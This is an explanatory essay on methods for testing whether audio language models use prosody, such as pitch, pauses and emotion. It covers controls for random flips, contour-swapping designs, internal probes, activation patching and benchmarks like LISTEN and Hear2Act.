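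An invented example shows how far selection alone can go. A model hears 200 sincere utterances. It calls each of 100 easy ones sarcastic 10% of the time, and each of 100 borderline ones 50% of the time. The tester runs it twice and keeps the utterances that it rejects both times, which will be about 81 easy ones and 25 borderline ones. In a third run on the same recordings, the model calls

81 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.5 ≈ 21

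of these 106 utterances sarcastic, or 19%. That equals the lowest Mandarin rate in the study, although nobody has edited anything.

The reverse test has the same problem. If the tester keeps the utterances that the model calls sarcastic both times, about one easy utterance and 25 borderline ones will remain. In the third run, about 13 of these 26 flip back, or 52%, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues report. Both tests can therefore appear to succeed even when prosody has no effect. This can also happen with a model that always gives the same answer to the same recording, because any slight change to the sound may change its answer for a borderline utterance.

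*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar pattern when comparing two versions of the language model Llama on 2,000 exam questions, with ten attempts at each. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall. Yet of 187 questions that the older version usually got right, the newer one did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. A tester who had kept only those 187 questions would have concluded that the update made the model worse.

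How much audio models vary from run to run depends on the model and the task. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, Li, Nayak and Coler (2026) had Qwen3-Omni rate the sarcasm of the same recordings six times with different random seeds. The reliability of a single rating was 0.40, so roughly 60% of the variation in single ratings did not come from stable differences between recordings. In *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), two runs of a language model on an identical medical case gave different decisions 2.5–23.7% of the time, depending on the model. Medical decisions and sarcasm are very different tasks, but Gemini's flip rates of 4.7–17.1% fall within that range, which is a good reason to run Gemini again on the unedited speech before attributing its flips to the edits.

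Random variation is a less likely explanation for the highest Qwen rates. If the edits had no effect, sincere utterances that the model had already labelled correctly should be called sarcastic no more often, on average, than sincere speech in general. A rate of 61% would then require the model to call at least 61% of all the sincere English utterances sarcastic. The edits probably caused some of those flips, through the pitch, the pauses or the loss of quality.

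The sample sizes add some uncertainty. Chen and colleagues report 95 edited English utterances, but 60.53% of 95 is 57.5, not a whole number. Their quality check covers 137 English and 391 Mandarin utterances. These are exactly the numbers of correct rejections used for the original profile, although they state that the edited utterances were a separate set.

### Counting flips in both directions

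The simplest remedy is to edit every utterance, whatever the model first answered, and count flips to "sarcastic" separately from flips away from it. If the edit only adds noise to the answers, the two counts should be about equal.

The total number of flips is much less informative. Let p₀ be the probability that the model calls an utterance sarcastic before the edit, and p₁ the probability afterwards. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate is

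½ [2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)².

The terms in square brackets are the flip rates between two runs on the original and between two runs on the edited version. Only the last term comes from the edit's effect, and squaring makes it tiny. If the edit raises the probability of "sarcastic" from 0.30 to 0.40 on each of 1,000 utterances, the expected flip rate is 46%, of which the last term contributes one percentage point. But if flips are counted separately by direction, about 280 go towards "sarcastic" and 180 away from it. McNemar's test then gives χ² = 100²/460 ≈ 21.7, which is highly significant.

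The tester also needs an edit that *shouldn't* produce the predicted change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, which changed 14.9% of a language model's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%. In the sarcasm test, the equivalent of the paraphrase could be lowering F0 by one and a half semitones and shortening the pauses. This edit would be about as large, but it should make the models less likely to answer "sarcastic". If false alarms rise as much as they do with higher pitch and longer pauses, the models are probably reacting to the editing itself.

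The test should also include sarcastic utterances. If a model treats high pitch and long pauses as signs of sarcasm, raising the pitch and lengthening the pauses should also make it detect some sarcasm that it had missed. Audio damage from the editing would be unlikely to improve its answers on sarcastic speech while worsening them on sincere speech, unless the model tends to answer "sarcastic" whenever the audio is poor. Lowering the pitch and shortening the pauses would reveal that tendency.

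### Separating pitch from pauses

Chen and colleagues changed pitch and pauses together, so their results can't show which mattered. A two-by-two design separates their effects by using four versions of each utterance, all processed by the same software. The false-alarm rates here are invented.

| | Original pauses | Longer pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Original pitch** | 20% | 45% |
| **Higher pitch** | 25% | 50% |

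Higher pitch adds five points to the false-alarm rate with either kind of pause, and longer pauses add 25 points at either pitch. The rate is 20% even when neither cue changes. A tester who ran only the bottom right version, on utterances the model had originally answered correctly, would attribute the entire 50% false-alarm rate to pitch and pauses. If that version had reached 80%, the combined effect of the two cues would have been larger than the sum of their separate effects.

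In a larger design of this type, Li and colleagues instructed a speech synthesiser to produce 24 sentences in eight versions each, covering every combination of fast or slow speech, loud or soft volume, and lively or flat pitch. From 100 attempts at each version, they selected recordings that differed mainly in the intended property. Qwen3-Omni rated slow speech about 0.31 points more sarcastic than fast speech on a five-point scale, while pitch variation and loudness had no significant effect. Only loudness significantly affected the ratings of 66 human listeners.

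This suggests that timing may also have mattered more than pitch in the study by Chen and colleagues. But Li and colleagues varied how lively the pitch was rather than how high, and the overall tempo rather than the pauses. The synthesiser may also have changed properties of the voice that they didn't measure.

### Exchanging contours in voice commands

A directed test for a home assistant needs sentences whose intent can change with the pitch contour. "Tu peux fermer la fenêtre ?" ("can you close the window?") can be a request or a question about ability. In *Do prosodic cues convey intent directly or through contrastive marking?*, Ruytenbeek and Trott (2025) recorded eight French speakers saying such sentences with each meaning and tested how 280 listeners understood them. The slope of F0 distinguished requests from questions in all four constructions, while mean F0 and duration were less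 consistent across wordings. Earlier work on French had linked a steeper rise to the question, so the prediction should be about slope rather than mean F0.

They also found that people usually take the "tu peux" form as a request. A model could learn the same preference from text and then need very strong prosody to overcome it. The preference is weaker for "Tu fermes la fenêtre ?" ("are you closing the window?"), so it may be a better test sentence.

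The exchange has four steps:

1. The same speaker records the sentence twice with each intent.
2. The tester marks the syllables and stretches or compresses each syllable's F0 contour to fit the same syllable in the other recording.
3. The software puts the question's contour on the statement and the statement's contour on the question, leaving duration and loudness as they were.
4. As a control, each recording also receives the contour from the speaker's *other* recording with the same intent. This involves similar editing but shouldn't change the answer.

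Listeners should then confirm that the exchange changes the intent they hear. *The perception of prosodic cues in Brazilian Portuguese statements and echo-questions* describes such an experiment with "Como você sabe", which means "as you know" as a statement and "how do you know?" as a question. The researchers put 19 simplified F0 contours on a recording of each, and 24 listeners judged the results. F0 explained most of the answers. Independently of F0, the recording originally spoken as a question received about 10% more "question" answers, because it kept its original duration and loudness.

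The same comparison can separate the effects of different cues on a model. Suppose it classifies statement recordings as questions 10% of the time with a statement's contour and 70% with a question's contour. For question recordings, the figures are 20% and 80%. Changing the contour then shifts the rate by 60 percentage points, while changing the rest of the recording shifts it by 10. If the model relied on the length of the last syllable instead, exchanging contours would make little difference. If the editing only disrupted the model's processing, both exchanged versions would tend towards the same default answer.

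A final rise doesn't always mean a question, though. *CLEESE*, which describes software for altering speech, cites an analysis of 216 questions in which yes/no questions most often had a falling pitch. In French, a rise can show that the speaker is about to continue, and *Rise Dynamics Determines Tune Perception in French* examines whether the shape of the rise helps listeners tell this from a question. The tester should therefore use contours from real recordings that listeners have understood correctly, rather than draw an artificial rise.

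To find out which part of the contour matters, the tester can change only the final word. *Instantaneous neural processing of communicative functions conveyed by speech prosody* describes Italian sentences with the same neutral opening words and either a rising or a falling final word. The tester can also change the contour gradually. *Perception and adaptation of receptive prosody in autistic adolescents* used 11 steps between "It's cooking." and "It's cooking?", changing F0 and duration together. A test of pitch alone would keep the durations fixed and apply all the steps to both the statement and the question recording. If the model uses pitch, "question" should become more likely with each step towards the question contour, whichever recording the tester started from. Distortion from the editing software should increase with distance from the original contour, so it would be worst at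 the question end for the statement recording and at the statement end for the question recording.

Korean allows a test with three possible answers. *Speech Intention Understanding in a Head-final Language* (2018) gives a sentence that is a question with a high final rise ("are you going slowly?"), a statement with a fall ("I am going slowly") and a command with a low rise or level pitch ("go slowly"). If a tester gives the statement a level ending, a model that uses prosody should answer "command", while a model that was merely disrupted by the change might just as well answer "question".

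Predicting the direction of the change in advance also helps when there are few speakers. With only five, a two-sided sign-flip test cannot reach p < 0.05, but the prediction justifies a one-sided test, which gives p = 1/32, or about 0.031, if all five speakers' results change in the predicted direction. Choosing the direction after seeing the results would double the risk of a false positive.

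## Finding out whether the model encodes prosody but does not act on it

Suppose a tester puts a question's contour on "La fenêtre est ouverte" and listeners hear it as a question, but the model still gives the intent of a statement. The audio encoder may have lost the contour. The network may have kept the contour but linked it to the wrong intent. Or it may have linked it to the right intent, but too weakly to change the answer. Peng and Nuchged call these failures of perception, interpretation and use. All three produce the same wrong answer, so telling them apart requires measurements inside the network.

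Scores on the LISTEN benchmark illustrate the problem. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked audio language models to identify a speaker's emotion under four conditions: neutral words in an emotional voice, words and voice that agree, words and voice that conflict (as in sarcasm), and sounds without words, such as sighs and laughter. On neutral sentences like "It's eleven o'clock", Qwen2.5-Omni was right 34.0% of the time from the recording alone, but only 19.8% when it also received the transcript, where guessing gives 12.5%. The transcript only repeated words already in the recording, so it apparently pulled the answers towards "neutral". A change in the instructions may explain part of the drop, because the prompts with a transcript asked about the words as well as the voice. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript, from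 34.9% to 41.7%. On wordless sounds, the five audio models scored 15.7% to 22.7%, below the 32.6% that a model would get by always naming the most common emotion.

The models evidently made poor use of the voice. But these scores can't show whether the encoders lost the information about emotion or the language models failed to use it.

### What a probe can find

Peng and Nuchged examined the internals of four open models (Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio). In each model, a projector converts the audio encoder's output into the input format of the language model that writes the answer. For questions and statements, they used 430 recordings from the IViE corpus, in which 72 speakers read three pairs of sentences. For emotion, they used CREMA-D and VESUS, in which actors repeat the same sentences with different emotions.

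A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal values as its input. Peng and Nuchged averaged these values over each recording to get a list h, and the probe computed

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the network alone. They tested each probe on speakers absent from its training data, and compared it with a probe on the same network with random weights. At the projector's output, the probes told questions from statements 71–81% of the time, compared with 51–58% for the random networks.

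However, one of the three sentence pairs is "We live in Ealing" and "You live in Ealing?", so a probe can tell the two apart by the pronoun alone. A probe that detected only the pronoun would get all of that pair right and half of the other two pairs, or 67% overall. Random networks may be too bad at distinguishing words to benefit from the pronoun, so beating them doesn't show that the model encodes prosody. The probes beat 67% by only 4–14 points. Scores for the two pairs with identical words would be better evidence.

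A low probe score can also mislead. Averaging the encoder's values over time discards their order, so a pitch rise on the last syllable may look much like a rise on the first. Before concluding that an encoder has lost the pitch contour, a tester should also probe the values for the last syllable alone.

Phi-4 showed the clearest failure of perception. On VESUS, a probe on its projector output identified which of four emotions was expressed only 42% of the time, no better than a probe on a random network, compared with 69–72% for the other models.

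*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) used a better control for the words. It studied English audiobooks in which software had assigned each word one of three levels of emphasis, based on the reader's F0, energy and duration. Giving each word its most common level is right 62.0% of the time, and the best text model reached 68.8%. A linear probe on the language model inside Qwen2-Audio reached 74.4%, which suggests that the probe used information from the sound.

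They also compared different speakers reading the same text. They trained a classifier on the layer of Whisper's encoder where a linear probe did best. Its predictions matched the recorded speaker's emphasis on 80.3% of the words, but matched another speaker's emphasis on only 65.8%. Text classifiers showed no such difference. The words are the same in both readings, so that layer must preserve something about how each person read them. This is useful background for claim (c), that pitch accents help a model find concepts, because it shows that information about emphasis beyond the words can survive at least partway through an encoder.

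### Reading an answer from intermediate layers

The language models in Peng and Nuchged's study have 28 or 32 layers. Each layer updates a list of values at every position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the list at the answer position into a score for each vocabulary item. The **logit lens** applies the same matrix to the list from an earlier layer. It needs no training, so it can't learn the task itself, as a probe might.

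For questions and statements, the lens computes

m = log Σ exp(z_q) − log Σ exp(z_s).

The z_q are the scores of "question", "asking", "query", the question mark and similar items, and the z_s are those of "statement", "fact" and so on. A positive m indicates "question".

Peng and Nuchged summarised the lens results with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question has a higher m than a randomly chosen statement (0.5 is chance). At the best layer, the AUC was 0.81–0.83 in Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4 and Audio Flamingo 3. In DeSTA2.5, a linear probe on the same state separated questions from statements perfectly. By their criterion of an AUC of at least 0.75, the contrast is readable inside all four models.

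The pronoun weakens this result too. It could produce an AUC of up to 0.78 by itself. It also provides a third of a bit of information, because it gives the answer for one sentence pair in three. Linear probes on the three models extracted 0.23–0.41 bits. Only DeSTA2.5's full bit is clearly more than the pronoun can explain.

The AUC can be high even if the model's answer never changes. If m is −2 for every question and −5 for every statement, the AUC is 1, but the model always answers "statement" because m is always negative. DeSTA2.5 answered "statement" on every recording.

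### Measuring how much of the cue reaches the answer

To measure use, Peng and Nuchged asked each model for its answer under three conditions. The **baseline** provides only the transcript, without revealing punctuation. The **audio** condition provides the recording. The **reference** provides the transcript with a written description such as "(asking a question)". They then calculated

recovery = (audio − baseline) / (reference − baseline),

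where each term is a recall. For emotions, it is the average recall over the four emotions. For questions, it is the share of questions that the model labels as questions.

For example, on a further collection of emotional speech, ESD-English, Qwen2.5-Omni had a recall of 0.159 from the transcript, 0.371 from the recording and 0.970 with the written description. So

recovery = (0.371 − 0.159) / (0.970 − 0.159) = 0.212 / 0.811 ≈ 26%.

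The model benefited about a quarter as much from the recording as from a written description. The lens AUC was only 0.63, meaning the emotion was not clearly readable inside the model, so Peng and Nuchged classify this case as a partial failure of interpretation rather than underuse.

Their main results cover eleven combinations of model and contrast. They left out DeSTA2.5 on CREMA-D because the model's training data included that collection.

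| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, underuse | 48%, underuse | 24%, partly misinterpreted |
| Phi-4 | 31%, underuse | 23%, not perceived | 16%, not perceived |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30%, underuse | 92%, near the reference | 43%, underuse |
| DeSTA2.5 | 0%, underuse | excluded | 59%, underuse |

Seven of the eleven combinations show underuse, but Audio Flamingo 3's 92% shows that an audio language model can use nearly all of a vocal cue, at least for acted emotions.

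The percentages for questions are harder to interpret. Recall is the share of questions that a model labels correctly, so a model that answers "question" more often whenever it receives audio would score higher even if it could not distinguish the two contours. Counting a pair as correct only when the model labels both recordings correctly would prevent this. The reference is also demanding, because "(asking a question)" almost gives the answer away, and a human listener who found a particular rise ambiguous would fall short of it too.

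### Changing the state to move the answer

A readable state might still not affect the answer. Peng and Nuchged tested whether it can by altering it at the answer position, near the end of the network (layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni).

One method adds a **class direction**. They subtracted the average state for statements from the average state for questions to get a direction d, and added a multiple of it to the state h of each new recording:

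h ← h + αd.

The remaining layers then ran as usual. Qwen2.5-Omni labelled 14% of the questions correctly with α = 0, 74% with α = 1, and all of them with α = 3. Splitting the emotions into two-way contrasts gave eighteen combinations of model and contrast, and the direction moved the scores as predicted in all eighteen.

The other method, **activation patching**, replaces the state with the one from a matched recording of the opposite class. In Qwen2.5-Omni, inserting a question's state into a statement raised the log odds of "question" by 1.15, and the reverse swap lowered them by the same amount. Swapping states at layer 1 had almost no effect, so a swap doesn't change the answer merely by disrupting the network.

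These experiments show that changing the state can change the model's answer, but not that the unaltered model relies on the state. With a large enough α, the model also classified some statements as questions, so the direction pushes it towards one answer rather than helping it tell questions from statements. The state is also so close to the output that it probably already contains most of the answer, so copying it is much like copying the answer. A state from a sentence worded as a question might work just as well.

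The two methods also give different results for DeSTA2.5. Setting α = 1 adds the average difference between the classes, so it should have roughly the same effect as a patch, and in the other three models it does. In DeSTA2.5, a patch raised the log odds by 7.15, but adding d raised them by only 0.29 per unit of α, and even at α = 8 none of the answers to questions changed from "statement" to "question". If the patch is the better guide, the model's final scores may already differ greatly between questions and statements, with a strong bias toward "statement" hiding the difference. Peng and Nuchged classify this case as complete underuse, but a poorly placed threshold would produce the same answers. Comparing the final log odds within each matched pair would help distinguish the two explanations.

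Showing that a model relies on what it encodes requires removing something from the unaltered model and checking whether performance drops. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) did this for emotion in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*. In three models, they set to zero the 0.5% of neurons whose activity was most specific to a given emotion. Accuracy on that emotion fell by 11.7–15.2 points, depending on the model and the selection method, while accuracy on other emotions changed by at most two points on average. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero changed accuracy by about half a point or less.

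The effect depended heavily on which neurons were silenced. When Zhao and colleagues silenced the neurons that were most active during an emotion, Audio Flamingo 3 lost about 35 points on that emotion and 35 on the others, so the damage was general. Even the emotion-specific neurons may be responding to emotional words rather than prosody, because the recordings came from three collections that LISTEN uses for its condition in which words and voice express the same emotion.

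For "La fenêtre est ouverte", the tester could set every recording's position along d to the average and check whether the model stops distinguishing the two versions. Doing the same along a random direction would serve as a control. The tester should also include questions with "est-ce que". If the model fails on those too, d represents questions in general, and the tester would have to intervene earlier, in the values that come from the audio.

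Giving internal features acoustic names can also be misleading. Peng and Nuchged trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from tens of thousands. In three of the models, the features that most influenced the question-or-statement answer had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the slope of F0, which leaves about 91% of the variation unexplained. In Audio Flamingo 3, the strongest correlation was with duration.

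None of these is simply a "rising pitch" feature. The Qwen2.5-Omni feature with a correlation of 0.30 is also among the three most influential for telling angry from neutral speech in CREMA-D, where its correlation with loudness is −0.67. It may respond to a mixture of cues, or help the model produce one-word answers of any kind. To justify naming a feature after an acoustic cue such as pitch, a tester should change F0 alone and check whether the feature changes with it.

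### Other reasons for a gap between probes and answers

A model whose internal states carry more readable information about prosody doesn't necessarily use it more. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, tested models on the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including whispering, laughing and sad speech. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe at the last layer of the language model identified the style 79% of the time, but the model's own descriptions of the speaker's tone matched the style only 19.7% of the time. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the figures were 74% and 53.7%. Qwen2-Audio gave the same description for all seven versions of 30.5% of the sentences, while Qwen2.5-Omni did so for 0.6%.

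The two models have nearly identical encoders, and Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5-Omni's training, which included generating speech. This is plausible, but the models also have different projectors and language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Vocabulary also explains part of the gap between the probe's results and the models' answers. The probe was trained on the seven labels, whereas the models gave free-form answers, and Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes described sad speech as "sleepy".

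A model may also fail to carry out the task at all. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio to label the emphasis of each word. It scored 39.2% with the recording and 43.1% without it, both lower than the 48.0% from labelling every word unemphasised. When they let it answer freely on 20 sentences, it mostly repeated the words without labels. The gap between its scores and the probe's 74.4% is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores emphasis specifically. The text model Qwen3.8 27B had a similar but smaller gap without audio. A probe reached 66.7%, while the model's own answers reached 62.0% even after 500 examples.

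The same caution applies to interventions that have no effect. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) gave six audio models recordings with written text that contradicted the voice, such as a transcript claiming that a female speaker was male. The models followed the text 78% of the time on average. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe could still identify the speaker's gender perfectly. Copying states from later layers into earlier ones to strengthen the audio did not help.

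Banerjee and colleagues then tried the method on conflicts between spoken and written words, the task other researchers had developed it for. It changed the outcome on only 26 of 300 items, helping on 14 and hurting on 12. Because the method failed where it should have worked, its failure on voices is not evidence of how the model handles them. A tester who swaps pitch contours needs a similar positive control, such as a simple classifier trained on F0. If the classifier's answers don't change either, the problem is probably in the edited contours.

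The answer format can also affect the result. When Banerjee and colleagues stopped the model's generated words from drawing on the false claim, the share of free-form answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%. Blocking the direct route from the claim to a multiple-choice answer left the share at 98%. The two blocks weren't identical, but the difference in results is a good reason to test both formats before concluding that a cue has no effect.

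### From hearing hesitation to asking another question

An assistant can also recognise a user's hesitation and then choose the wrong action. Liu and colleagues tested for this with Hear2Act, a benchmark of 480 simulated conversations. The user begins by asking for something, such as a cheap flight, and has three needs they don't mention at first. The assistant asks questions and makes recommendations, and it succeeds if it ends with the best of eleven options.

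Each scenario has two versions. If the user prefers daytime travel and the recommended flight is at night, the user states the preference in one version and says only "That could work" in a hesitant voice in the other. Both versions have the same options and user needs, and the simulated user follows fixed rules about what to reveal.

When the need was unspoken, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio succeeded in an average of 14.3% of conversations with the transcript alone and only 15.1% with the audio added. Liu and colleagues then had the models first write down, based on the audio, whether the recommendation was resolved, and use this note with the transcript to choose the next action. Success rose to 39.6%, almost as high as the 40.5% with a note that was always correct. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised the user's state from 85% of the recordings. The models could therefore extract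 the information from the audio, but it hardly affected their decisions until they wrote it down.

The note may also help for a reason unrelated to the voice, by prompting the model to consider whether the user has further needs. Liu and colleagues tested this on five text models in 48 scenarios. The models' success rate was 34.8% without a note, 53.3% with a note that always read "unresolved", and 68.1% with the correct note. So a constant label, which contains no information about the user's voice, produced more than half the gain.

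The audio models need a similar control, in which they write the note from the transcript alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run one, so some of the rise from 15.1% to 39.6% may not depend on the sound.

The text models' results show that prosody is most useful when users don't say what they need. Across all 480 scenarios, giving these models the correct state raised their success by 36.8 percentage points when the need was unspoken, but by only 6.3 points when the user had stated it, because the words already provided most of what the assistant needed to know.

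### Command classifiers and newer systems

Most of these findings concern models that combine an audio encoder with a language model trained on large amounts of text, which may strongly bias them toward answering from the words. The French end-to-end model has no such language model and receives no written instructions, so it can't misinterpret a prompt or use the wrong name for an intent. The recovery rates of 30–36% are therefore not estimates for a command classifier.

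A command classifier could well still encode prosody without acting on it, because it may have been trained on commands whose words are enough to determine the intent. Probes and patching would work on such a model with small changes. The logit lens would not work on recurrent layers like those in the French model, because their values aren't in the same format as the final layer's, so the tester would have to train a probe at each layer instead.

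The recovery scale needs different end points too, since the model accepts only audio. A flattened recording of "La fenêtre est ouverte" could serve as the baseline, the natural question as the audio condition, and a flattened "Est-ce que la fenêtre est ouverte" as the reference. Suppose the model gives *check_device* for 5% of the baseline recordings, 35% of the natural questions and 95% of the reference recordings. Recovery is then (35 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 33%. The tester should also run natural statements, to make sure the model isn't just answering *check_device* more often, and copy synthesis, to check whether the software damages the audio.

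The evidence is thinner for newer systems. Peng and Nuchged did not test mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-Omni, which send each input through only some of their components, or models that reply directly in speech. Researchers outside the companies can't probe closed models at all. LISTEN's results show that Gemini 2.5 Pro makes some use of the voice when the words are neutral. The sarcasm edits changed some of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's answers, but that test had no baseline for random changes.

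More recently, *Diagnose, Then Refine* (2026), a study of speech synthesis, tested how well audio models could identify stressed words and pauses. Professional annotators marked both in 200 pairs of neutral and expressive recordings. Gemini 3 Pro matched their marks better than the other audio models did, but its F1 for pauses was only 0.532. Such errors would limit an assistant that had to recognise hesitation from a pause, even if it made good use of the prosody it detected.

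Training can also change how much a model uses vocal cues, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models that had neglected these cues, retraining selected layers restored their use more effectively than retraining every layer. Testers can repeat matched-content pairs and the written-note comparison from Hear2Act on each new closed system, because both require only the model's answers.
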